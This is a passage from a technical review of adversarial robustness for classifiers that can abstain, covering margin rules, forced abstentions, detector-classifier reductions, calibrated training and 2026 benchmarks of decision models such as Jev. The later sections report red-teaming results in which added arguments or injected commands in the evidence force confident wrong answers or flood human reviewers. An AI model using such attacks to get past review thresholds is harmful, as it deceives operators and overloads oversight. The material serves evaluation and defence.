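Al Makdah and colleagues tested four networks on handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ tolerance of 0.3. Each had a different limit on how steeply its output could change. Without abstention, the network with the loosest limit had the lowest nominal error and the highest adversarial error, and the one with the strictest limit had the reverse. Raising the confidence threshold increased nominal error and reduced adversarial error for all four. The researchers leave open whether tightening the limit or raising the threshold gives the better trade-off.

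### The margin rule

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, study a simple way to choose the region: abstain on any input within a distance γ of the decision boundary. Give each clean input a signed margin, which is its distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the classifier gets the input wrong. Let $F(z)$ be the share of inputs whose signed margin is below $z$. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that

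$$\text{nominal error} = F(\gamma), \qquad \text{adversarial error} \le F(\varepsilon - \gamma)$$

The first part holds because the classifier answers correctly only when the signed margin exceeds γ. The second holds because an attacker who wants a wrong answer has to move the input γ past the boundary. A change of size ε can do this only if the input's original signed margin is at most ε − γ.

In the two-class example, the bound is exact, and the success and failure curve already gives both errors. At ε = 0.5, the two errors sum to 18.15% with no margin, 13.36% at a margin of 0.25, 18.15% at 0.5 and 31.47% at 0.75.

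Until the margin reaches half the tolerance, each added point of nominal error reduces adversarial error by more than a point, and beyond that by less than a point. Laidlaw and Feizi propose minimising nominal error plus λ times adversarial error, where λ reflects how much the user fears an attack. In the example, the best margin is 0.25 when λ = 1, and a larger λ would justify a wider one.

Nobody can compute an input's distance to a deep network's decision boundary exactly, so Laidlaw and Feizi's classifier runs an attack on each input and abstains if it finds a change of up to γ that alters its answer. The attack makes every answer slow, and if it is too weak to find such a change, the classifier answers when it should abstain.

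They tried the rule on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ tolerance of 8/255:

| Margin γ | Right, clean | Abstains, clean | Wrong, clean | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

The theorem predicts the nominal errors well. At a margin of 8/255, nominal error should equal the robust error without abstention, which was 50.9%, and the measured nominal error was 50.3%. The adversarial error of 11.7% is far below the bound of 22.9%. This may be because some inputs that the network already gets wrong have no perturbed copy within the attacker's range that it confidently misclassifies, or because the attack failed to find such copies.

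Laidlaw and Feizi also trained networks with an extra "abstain" output, using a method called CARL. During training, an altered picture incurs little loss if the network gives a high score to either the true class or the abstain output. One such network was right on 64.4% of clean pictures and had an adversarial error of 28.2%, both slightly better than the margin rule at 4/255. The real improvement may be larger, because CARL had to withstand six attacks and the margin rule only one. Either way, getting adversarial error down to about 12% meant giving up right answers on roughly half of the clean pictures.

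### Forced abstention

An attacker can make a classifier abstain on an input it would otherwise have answered correctly. Adversarial error counts this forced abstention as a successful defence, although the user has lost a correct answer. In the two-class example with a margin of 0.5, the classifier correctly answers a plus input at $x = 0.8$. An attacker with a tolerance of 0.5 can't move the input to −0.5, which a wrong answer would require, but can move it to 0.4, where the classifier abstains.

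The attacker can do this to every plus input between 0.5 and 1.0 and to the corresponding minus inputs, together 34.13% of all inputs. On another 15.87%, the classifier fails to give a right answer even without an attack. The attacker can therefore prevent a right answer on 50% of inputs, compared with 15.87% if the same classifier could not abstain. In general, the option to abstain raises this share from $F(\varepsilon)$ to $F(\varepsilon + \gamma)$, so a wider margin makes the classifier harder to mislead but easier to stop from working.

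Forcing a classifier to abstain greatly helps an attacker who wants to shut down an automated service, but it does not help one who wants to get a malicious program past a filter if the filter sends that program to an analyst.

### How cheap an abstention has to be

To weigh the two kinds of damage, give a wrong answer a cost of 1 and an abstention a cost of $d$, and charge $d$ for every abstention, with or without an attack. Suppose the attacker does as much harm as possible, which means causing a wrong answer where that is feasible and an abstention elsewhere. At ε = 0.5, the outcomes in the two-class example are:

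| | Wrong | Abstains | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, always answers | 2.275% | 0% | 0.02275 |
| Clean, margin 0.5 | 0.135% | 15.731% | 0.00135 + 0.15731$d$ |
| Attacked, always answers | 15.866% | 0% | 0.15866 |
| Attacked, margin 0.5 | 2.275% | 47.725% | 0.02275 + 0.47725$d$ |

Under attack, the margin lowers the average cost if

$$d < \frac{0.15866 - 0.02275}{0.47725} \approx 0.285$$

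and on clean inputs if

$$d < \frac{0.02275 - 0.00135}{0.15731} \approx 0.136$$

The limits differ because, under attack, the wrong answers the margin prevents rise more than sixfold, from 2.1% of inputs to 13.6%, while the abstentions only triple.

If the penalty for abstaining is less than 0.136 of the penalty for a wrong answer, the margin is worth having whether or not anyone attacks, and above 0.285 it is never worth having. Between the two, its value depends on how often attacks happen. At an abstention penalty of $d = 0.2$, the margin raises the average penalty on clean inputs by about 0.010 and lowers it on attacked inputs by about 0.040, so it reduces the overall average once attackers alter more than about 20% of inputs.

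The limit on $d$ is low under attack because the attacker can force abstentions. If the attacker wanted only wrong answers and left an input alone when it couldn't cause one, the classifier would abstain on 13.6% of inputs, all of which it would otherwise have gotten wrong. The margin would then be worthwhile at any $d$ below 1.

These limits come from comparing a margin of 0.5 with no margin, and another width may be better than either. For $d$ below one half, the margin that minimises the average cost is $\tfrac{1}{8}\ln\frac{1-d}{d}$ on clean inputs, which is Chow's rule, and $\tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{1-d}{d}$ under attack at ε = 0.5. At $d = 0.2$ these margins are 0.17 and 0.35. Someone who expects constant attack should therefore abstain more readily in this example, even after counting the cost of every forced abstention.

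Assuming a fixed cost per abstention is a simplification. If people have to handle the abstentions, a thousand in an hour may cost far more than a thousand times what one costs.

### Charging more for small changes

A classifier that abstains on a badly distorted road sign is being sensible, but one that abstains because a few pixels changed by 1% is nearly useless. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, therefore make the cost of an abstention depend on the size of the change, $r$. Abstaining on a clean input costs as much as a wrong answer, and the cost never rises as $r$ grows. They use two versions:

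- The step loss charges the full cost of 1 for abstaining on changes up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the tolerance, and nothing beyond that.
- The ramp loss charges $(1 - r/\varepsilon)^t$, which falls gradually to zero at the full tolerance.

For each input, the attacker picks whichever allowed change costs the classifier most, and the average of these costs is the total robust loss.

Their motivating case is a handwritten-digit classifier trained with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the method that tends to leave attackers with low-confidence errors. At an ℓ∞ tolerance of 0.4, it abstained on only 1.82% of clean digits. For 75.50% of digits, it classified the clean image correctly and made no confident error under attack. Yet for 99.30% of digits, a change of 0.02 or less was enough to make it abstain.

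The step loss exposes this. Chen and colleagues compared that network with others at a tolerance of 0.3, where lower is better:

| Method | Step, α = 0 | Step, α = 0.05 | Step, α = 0.1 | Ramp, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-calibrated training | 0.168 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.075 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.133 |

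At α = 0, abstaining adds to the loss only on clean digits. At α = 0.05, abstaining on digits changed by up to 0.015 also adds to the loss, and the first network's loss rises from 0.168 to 0.926.

CPR is Chen and colleagues' own method, a margin rule that uses a short PGD attack to check whether the answer is stable. It has the lowest step losses in the table but does worse than TRADES on the ramp loss. They say this is because CPR tends to abstain on more heavily perturbed digits, many of which a good network could classify correctly, and the ramp loss penalizes those abstentions too.

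Their tests of individual attacks give a direct measure of forced abstention. The last column below counts every abstention within the tolerance as a failure, and shows the result of the strongest attack:

| Network with CPR | Abstaining under attack is free | Abstaining under attack is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, adversarial training | 96.1% | 12.3% |
| Digits, TRADES | 95.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 57.4% | 44.4% |
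| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 57.2% | 45.9% |

An attacker could hardly ever make the digit networks answer wrongly but could stop them from answering almost every time. On CIFAR-10 the difference is only 11 to 13 points, at least partly because the margin is much smaller relative to the tolerance (0.0055 against 8/255, compared with 0.1 against 0.3 for the digit networks).

Chen and colleagues recommend plotting the error against α so that readers can decide how heavily to penalize abstaining. In the two-class example with a margin of 0.5, the curve rises from 15.87% at α = 0, which is the nominal error, to 50% at α = 1, which is the share of inputs on which an attacker can prevent a correct answer.

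Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025) keep the simpler accounting in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, where abstaining is an error only when there is no attacker. Their test sees many samples from one of two distributions, and an attacker may have replaced some of the samples. They find that the faster clean errors must shrink as samples accumulate, the more slowly errors under attack can shrink. In a footnote, they suggest requiring an answer up to some level of corruption and allowing abstention only beyond it, much like the step loss.

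### A detector implies a classifier at half the tolerance

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, even when abstaining under attack carries no penalty, recognising altered inputs is easier than classifying them only by a factor of two in the tolerance. A detector here is a classifier that can reject inputs. It is robust on an input at tolerance ε if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered copy within ε.

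From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that always answers and is robust at ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved a clean input $x$ by at most ε/2, to $\hat x$:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives an answer, return that answer.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search everything within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for an input that the detector accepts, and return its answer for that input.

Every input in the search is within ε/2 of $\hat x$, and so within ε of $x$, where the detector never gives a wrong answer. The search always finds an input the detector accepts, because $x$ itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of $\hat x$. The classifier is therefore right on every input where the detector was robust. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

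The converse also holds under the usual norms. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it abstains whenever some input within ε/2 would get a different answer, which is the margin rule with γ = ε/2. In the two-class example, the classifier's robust error at 0.25 and both of the detector's errors at 0.5 are all 6.68%. The detector tolerates larger perturbations but is less accurate on clean inputs, which it answers correctly only as often as the original classifier did under attack.

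Chen and colleagues extend the converse to their step loss. If abstaining is penalized for changes up to αε but not for larger ones, the construction requires a classifier that is robust at $(1+\alpha)\varepsilon/2$. The advantage of abstaining shrinks steadily as α rises and disappears at α = 1.

Limits on classifiers therefore carry over to detectors at twice the tolerance. In the task with 10,000 weak features, no classifier with 99% clean accuracy can exceed 19% robust accuracy at a tolerance of 0.06. It follows that no detector that correctly answers 99% of clean inputs can be robust on more than 19% at 0.12. (Tramèr's text halves the tolerance here instead of doubling it, which looks like a slip.)

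### Checking what detectors claim

The classifier in Tramèr's proof isn't practical, because searching every picture within ε/2 is intractable, but the proof is useful for checking published claims. A claim that a detector reaches 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies that a classifier can reach 90% at 4/255, which researchers know is hard to achieve.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at an ℓ2 tolerance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45. The best existing classifier reached 30% at that tolerance. For another detector, the claim was at least 74% on handwritten digits at an ℓ2 tolerance of 8.9, more than the average distance from an image of a digit to the nearest image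 of a different digit.

Classifiers have improved since, but not enough to make the strongest claims plausible. The claims for two of the CIFAR-10 detectors, 81% robust accuracy at 20/255 and 80% at 26/255, imply classifiers with the same robust accuracy at half those distances, 10/255 and 13/255. The leading classifier on RobustBench reaches 75.28% at only 8/255.

Tramèr's main explanation is that most inventors had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. Researchers later broke several of these detectors.

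Failing the check is a good reason to suspect a claim, but it doesn't strictly prove the claim wrong, since a very slow classifier might be much more robust than any fast one. Tramèr considers this unlikely because current evidence suggests that robustness depends more on training data than on computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. It uses unlimited computing power only when classifying inputs, not in training. A detector can also pass the check and still be worthless, because a claim modest enough to pass may still be false.

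Certified results, which weak attacks can't inflate, are consistent with the factor of two. The best certified detector that Tramèr lists for CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. However, proof methods limit both numbers, which weakens this support. The reduction also requires a measure of size under which the combined effect of two changes is never larger than the sum of their sizes. The usual measure for stickers and patches, the number of adjacent pixels they cover, doesn't meet this condition.

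### Guarantees for learners that abstain

Some theorems do promise low error to a learner that can abstain, but each restricts the attacker in a way that the usual tests don't. Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), limit how many inputs the attacker changes instead of how much each one changes. The learner has $n$ labelled training examples and a batch of $n$ unlabelled test inputs, a share $q$ of which an attacker has replaced with anything at all. Every abstention costs $d$, including those on attacked inputs. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the average cost is at most

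$$d\,q + \frac{2v\log_2 2n + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of possible labelling rules is. With $n$ = 100,000, $v$ = 10, $\delta$ = 0.01, $d$ = 0.2 and 5% of inputs replaced, the bound is 1.0% + 0.36% = 1.36%.

The first term is the loss the learner would incur by abstaining on exactly the inputs the attacker replaced. The learner isn't told which inputs those are, but it achieves nearly the same result. It considers every labelling rule that fits the training data and chooses where to abstain to minimize its loss under the worst of these rules. Abstaining on exactly the replaced inputs is one of its options, so its choice can't have a worse guarantee than that.

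The guarantee assumes that the true labels contain no noise and come from a known class of rules, that the attacked inputs follow the same rule, and that the learner sees the whole test batch before answering. It also needs a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in the class, which can be intractable. Robustness tests usually let the attacker alter every input, so $q = 1$ and the bound is slightly above $d$, the loss from always abstaining. Kalai and Kanade say that their algorithms aren't robust to small changes but may at least abstain on the changed inputs.

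The task is harder without a clean training set. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a learner that receives $T$ inputs one at a time and sees each correct label after responding. An attacker inserts some of the inputs, and the learner never finds out which. The learner's total error counts all wrong answers, plus abstentions on ordinary inputs. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, this total can grow as slowly as $\log T$. Edelman and Goel prove that if the learner doesn't know the distribution, the total must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ for some classes of rules with a VC dimension of only 1. With a million inputs and ignoring constants, that is a total error of about 1,000 instead of 14. For rules that split a plane with a straight line, they prove the first guarantee of this kind for a learner that doesn't know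 the distribution, with total error growing roughly as $T^{2/3}$.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, study an attacker who can move the features that a network computes just before its final layer. The attacker can move them any distance, but only along a random line or within a random subspace. They prove that every classifier without an option to abstain fails against this attacker. In a huge ball around the data, at least one class covers no more than half of the ball, so a random line from an input of that class reaches a region assigned to another class with a probability of nearly one half or more.

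A classifier that can abstain doesn't have to assign all that empty space to a class. Balcan and colleagues' version returns the class of the nearest training example if that example is within distance τ, and abstains otherwise. To cause an error, the attacker's line has to pass within τ of a training example from another class, which is very unlikely when there are many features and the classes are well separated. A second theorem limits how often the classifier abstains on clean inputs, provided each class forms clusters that the training examples cover densely.

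On CIFAR-10 with 512 features, an ordinary linear classifier failed on 100% of attacked inputs when the attacker moved features along a random line. With τ = 2, and after removing training examples that were too close to another class, the nearest-example rule gave wrong answers on 4.8% of attacked inputs and abstained on 3.3% of clean ones. The 4.8% doesn't include forced abstentions, and this attacker can force one on every input by moving its features far from all the training examples. An attacker who could choose the direction could instead force a wrong answer by moving the features to a training example of another class.

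## Do confidence thresholds hold up under attack?

A confidence threshold stops an attack only if altered inputs get lower scores than unaltered ones. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect this, and the altered panda image scored higher than the original. Some researchers have therefore trained networks to give altered inputs low confidence. Others have tested whether networks built for other purposes give lower confidence under attack.

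### Training a network to be unsure

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), Stutz, Hein and Schiele changed the scores that a network learns to give adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to be certain of the true class everywhere within the tolerance. Their method blends that target with an even spread over all $K$ classes. For a change δ, the target score of the true class is

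$$\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

With ten classes, the target confidence is 1 for the unaltered picture, 0.41 for a change one tenth the size of the tolerance, and 0.10 for a change half its size. These targets are meant to keep the network's confidence low for changes beyond the tolerance too, and for kinds of change not used in training.

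The method also reduces the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. Suppose the data consist of two inputs that lie ε apart and belong to different classes, one of which makes up 30% of the data. Adversarial training requires the classifier to be certain of both classes at both inputs, so the lowest error it can reach is 30%, by always predicting the more common class. The new method can classify both inputs correctly because it doesn't require certainty at distance ε. On CIFAR-10, its clean error without a threshold was 10.1%, compared with 8.3% for ordinary training and 16.6% for adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and altered pictures.

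Stutz and colleagues used only clean inputs to set each network's threshold, choosing it so that the network still answered 99% of the clean inputs it classified correctly. They then counted the inputs for which some allowed change produces a wrong answer above the threshold, and divided that by the number for which some allowed change produces any answer above it. Leaving an input unchanged counts as an allowed change, so the second number is close to the size of the test set. The result is therefore close to the failure rate on the success and failure curve, and neither measure counts forced abstentions as failures.

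These are the errors for two datasets, where both methods trained only on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03:

| Change | SVHN, adversarial | SVHN, calibrated | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-10, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1, 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| ℓ0, 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
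| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

The calibrated network does much better on most kinds of change not used in its training. The exception is a larger ℓ∞ change on CIFAR-10, where both networks fail on more than nine in ten pictures. Even for the kind of change used in training, the CIFAR-10 network is confidently wrong on about two-thirds of pictures. A network with ordinary training and the same 99% rule has an error of 100% under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, so the threshold gives it no protection. Raising the thresholds until they keep only 98% or 95% of right answers helps only slightly.

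Measuring such a defence requires many attacks. Stutz and his co-authors ran seven attacks with many restarts and kept the most confident wrong answer for each image. On SVHN, the most effective single attack run gave an error of 23.6% for the calibrated network, while all the runs together gave 39.1%. For adversarial training, the older method, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Relying on that single run would therefore have understated the calibrated network's error by 15.5 points, compared with 3.9 points for adversarial training.

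The steep fall in the target score also makes it easy to force a network to abstain. Chen and colleagues found that tiny changes made such a network abstain on nearly every digit.

### Confidence in robustly trained networks

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with networks of the same designs that had no adversarial training. The robust networks were less confident, especially in their wrong answers.

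To see whether confidence could reveal an attack, they paired clean pictures that a network got right with attacked pictures that it got wrong. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that the right answer in such a pair has the higher confidence. Guessing scores 0.5. The averages were:

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary networks | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.52 | 0.92 |
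| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100, Square Attack | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Adversarial training usually uses PGD or something close to it, so Square Attack was unfamiliar to all the networks. On average, the robust networks did no worse under Square Attack than under PGD, and the gap closed because the ordinary networks did better. This supports a narrower conclusion than that of Grabinski and colleagues, who argue that robust networks overfit the attacks they trained on and detect errors about as weakly as ordinary networks under unfamiliar ones. The ordinary networks probably did better because Square Attack, as the paper describes it, stops once the answer changes, so its wrong answers lie just past the decision boundary, where ordinary networks are unsure too. An unfamiliar attack that continued until the network was confident in its wrong answer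 would be a better test of a threshold.

An AUC of 0.92 can overstate how well a confidence threshold works, because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that reject most correct answers. At the 99% threshold used by Stutz and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network still gave wrong answers confident enough to pass on 47.6% of the images it had first classified correctly.

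The calibration figures in the same paper are harder to use. The paper reports an average calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 pictures of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. Ordinary networks usually get well over 90% of these pictures right, so a gap of 0.67 between confidence and accuracy would require an average confidence below 0.4, but these networks are very confident. The figure may instead be the average confidence of wrong answers. Grabinski and colleagues also say that robust networks aren't always better calibrated on clean data, only less overconfident.

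### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, published in July, tested adversarial training specifically for classifiers that can abstain. They also propose a new method, evidential adversarial training. Their network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each class, and the scores are

$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}, \qquad \alpha_k = e_k + 1$$

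With three classes and evidence of 8, 0 and 0, the first class scores 9/11, or 0.82. With no evidence, each class scores one third. The classifier abstains when the scores are too evenly spread, as measured by their entropy.

Training penalises any difference in $\log \alpha_k$ between a picture and its most damaging altered copy. If no logarithm moves by more than ρ, no score can change by more than a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. For ρ = 0.1, a score of 0.82 can't fall below 0.67, so the decision to answer or abstain is fairly stable. This guarantee is conditional, because there is no proof that the logarithms will move so little on new pictures.

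The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two network designs and four ways of varying the training images. The attacks were AutoAttack and PGD, with perturbations of up to 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 128/255 under ℓ2. The main selective measure is the area under the curve of wrong answers, as a share of all inputs, against coverage, and a lower area is better.

This area depends on accuracy as well as on confidence. If a classifier gets a share $e$ of inputs wrong and its confidence is unrelated to correctness, the area is $e/2$. If every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one, errors appear only once coverage exceeds $1-e$, and the area is $e^2/2$. The last column below gives that smallest possible area for each method's accuracy under AutoAttack. The results are for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, with the basic way of varying pictures:

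| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Area under attack | Smallest possible area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 51.63% | 12.32% | 11.70% |
| Adversarial training, AWP | 85.28% | 53.57% | 11.64% | 10.78% |
| TRADES | 84.53% | 52.92% | 12.82% | 11.08% |
| TRADES, AWP | 84.89% | 55.85% | 11.26% | 9.75% |
| IKL-AT | 85.04% | 56.18% | 11.27% | 9.60% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 84.97% | 50.35% | 14.03% | 12.33% |
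| Evidential | 88.16% | 55.38% | 10.70% | 9.95% |

(AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training. IKL-AT and TRADES-EMFF are more recent variants.)

Sournac and colleagues conclude that better robust accuracy doesn't reliably make confidence more informative. They cite IKL-AT and TRADES with AWP as accurate under attack but comparatively weak on the area measure. However, their own table gives these two the lowest, and therefore best, areas of the six older methods. The conclusion still holds after adjusting for accuracy. Both areas are at least 1.5 points above the smallest possible for the method's accuracy, while plain adversarial training, which is much less accurate, is only 0.6 points above its minimum.

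The new method has the lowest area, but subtracting its own minimum in the same way leaves 0.75 points, slightly more than for plain adversarial training. Its advantage over plain adversarial training under attack therefore comes from making fewer errors, at least in this setting. Its confidence does separate errors from correct predictions better than that of the other older methods.

Evidential training improved on the best older compromise, TRADES with AWP, in both accuracy (71.84% against 70.29%) and area (6.52% against 7.68%, where lower is better), averaged over clean and attacked pictures and over the four ways of varying the training data. But AutoAttack looks for any wrong answer, confident or not, so an attacker trying to get past the threshold could do more damage than these areas show.

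Area scores also don't show how few images some of these networks can classify under a strict error limit. With the risk of error under AutoAttack limited to 5%, three of the older methods could classify only 26%, 23% and 18% of the images.

### Decision models behind a review threshold

The question became commercial in 2026 with decision models such as TypeSafe's Jev. A decision model takes instructions, evidence and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of text. Operators often act automatically on confident answers and send the rest to a person.

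*JevBreak*, an October 2026 paper by researchers at Anaconda's Enkrypt AI, tested seven such models on 240 text records. The records came from 16 tasks, such as routing complaints and judging whether a leaked password is real. Each wrong option on each record was a separate target for the attacker, for a total of 990. The attacker could add text to the evidence but couldn't change the existing evidence, the question or the options.

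In this table, accuracy under attack is the share of all 240 records that a model answered correctly and on which the attacker couldn't force any wrong option. Attack success is the share of targets the attacker reached, counting only records the model answered correctly before the attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 39.6% | 31.6% |
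| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 35.0% | 36.6% |
| clef | 95.4% | 8.7% | 69.1% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 1.7% | 88.2% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 8.3% | 78.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 10.8% | 57.3% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 0.0% | 99.4% |

Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of resistance to the attack here. The clef and gpt-6-luna models are within half a percentage point of each other in accuracy on clean records, but the attack succeeded 19 percentage points more often on gpt-6-luna.

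To test thresholds, the Enkrypt AI researchers define *threshold exposure*. They take the records that the model answers correctly, with a probability of at least τ, when it isn't under attack. Exposure is the share of targets on those records for which the attack produces the chosen wrong answer, also with a probability of at least τ. At τ = 0.85, exposure was between 0.3% and 4.9% for the two Jev versions, clef and strands-2B. It was about 20% for decider-4b and gpt-6-luna, and nearly 90% for GLiNER2.5, whose typical wrong answer under attack had a probability of 0.99.

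The low exposure figures may understate the risk for two reasons. First, the search stopped as soon as the model chose the target, without trying to raise the target's probability. On the four models where the threshold seemed to work, the typical forced answer had a probability between 0.61 and 0.75, and a longer search might have pushed some of these past 0.85. Second, exposure is a percentage of targets, and each record has about four targets on average. If every success fell on a different record, an exposure of 4.9% would mean a wrong confident decision on about a fifth of the records.

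Exposure also leaves out records that the model got wrong or was unsure about before the attack. In the two-class example with a margin of 0.5 and ε = 0.5, exposure is therefore zero, even though the failure rate is 2.28%.

Attacks that missed their target still pushed between 66% and 91% of the attacked confident decisions below 0.85 confidence, where a person would have to review them. An attacker who can't change the outcomes can therefore still flood the reviewers with cases, and a higher threshold makes this easier.

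High confidence on the unattacked record was a much weaker sign of resistance to attack for gpt-6-luna than for Jev. On Jev, the attack succeeded on 62% of the quarter of targets where the model's lead over the other options was smallest, and on 21% of the quarter where it was largest. On gpt-6-luna, the rates were 89% and 84%.

### The same model under other measures

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev 1.13 with a confidence threshold of 0.8, using only questions that Jev answered correctly and confidently without an attack. Under attack, coverage (the share of answers above the threshold) fell from 99.4% to 58.7%, so a person would have to handle the remaining 41.3%. Selective risk (the share of answers above the threshold that were wrong) was 23.5% under attack. Jev therefore gave a confident wrong answer to 13.8% of attacked requests (58.7% × 23.5%).

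At a threshold of 0.99, the classifier answered 37.7% of requests, and 7.9% of those answers were wrong, or about 3% of all requests. The stricter threshold prevented most of the wrong decisions, but only by sending more than 60% of requests to people.

The averages conceal a large difference between kinds of alteration. The last column is coverage multiplied by selective risk:

| Change to the evidence | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong confident decisions |
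|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased sentence | 85.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Synonyms | 78.6% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Altered characters | 72.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 33.3% | 81.6% | 27.2% |
| Command to give a wrong answer | 42.1% | 98.1% | 41.3% |

The threshold works well against rewording but poorly against added arguments and commands. An operator who tested it only with synonyms would have seen almost no wrong decisions.

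The 13.8% doesn't contradict the exposure of under 5% for the same version of Jev. Hu and colleagues used a lower threshold, different questions and different attacks, and they counted any wrong answer, whereas exposure includes only the wrong answer the attacker chose. They also applied their threshold to Jev's own confidence value, while *JevBreak* uses the probability Jev assigns to its chosen option. TypeSafe hasn't published the formula for Jev's confidence value, so 0.8 on one scale may not be equivalent to 0.8 on the other.

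Hu and colleagues took more care than most to exclude edits that change what the correct answer is. They used language models to review the candidate edits and discarded 28% of them. But when another model labelled 52 of the difficult cases, it agreed with the various stages of the review only 65% to 75% of the time. The attacks changed 46.3% of Jev's correct answers, or 32.3% if every discarded edit counts as a failed attack.

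The same check matters even more in *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 model configurations on text and 17 on images. At least one altered copy fooled Jev on 69.7% of the text samples it had first answered correctly. That rate fell to 36.6% when counting only copies that kept their correct label according to two other language models. *DecisionRobust* reports attack success rates without a confidence threshold, so its results don't show how many of these errors an operator using one would have caught.

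A model's robustness ranking can change a lot depending on the attack. Altered-text attacks succeeded against a version of GLiNER2.5 11.4% of the time, the lowest rate among models not used to select the attacks. Injected instructions made the same version give the attacker's chosen answer 55.3% of the time. In *JevBreak*, where the attacker searched against each model directly, GLiNER2.5 was the easiest to fool.

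In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied the threshold without an attacker. They had Jev judge other models' answers and passed the uncertain cases to a larger model, GPT-6. On the 3,744 items where Jev's probability was at least 0.9, Jev was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. With a threshold fixed in advance, the combined system was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 new pairs of answers, at 41% of the cost.

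Even so, the signal weakened when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. The AUC for detecting Jev's errors was 0.76 on these pairs, compared with 0.84 on pairs of similar style. The threshold became less reliable even though nobody had searched for inputs that would fool Jev. Li and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold using about 100 labelled examples from the task at hand.

### What tuning on clean data settles

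Li and colleagues' results are good evidence that a threshold can work on the kind of data used to choose it. They can't be used to predict how well it will work under attack, because clean data contain no information about how much an attacker can change the confidence scores.

The two-class example makes this precise. Take the original and narrow classifiers at ε = 0.5, where both have a robust error of 15.87% if they must always answer. Give each one the threshold that keeps 99% of its right answers on clean inputs:

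| | Original classifier | Narrow classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the distance from zero | 0.078 | 0.139 |
| Clean right answers kept | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong confident decisions under attack | 12.4% | 7.2% |
| Inputs on which an attacker can prevent a right answer | 19.9% | 29.6% |

The same rule works equally well for both classifiers on clean data, but the 99% figure doesn't show how they will fail under attack. Under attack, the original classifier makes more confident wrong decisions, while the narrow one is easier to stop from answering correctly.

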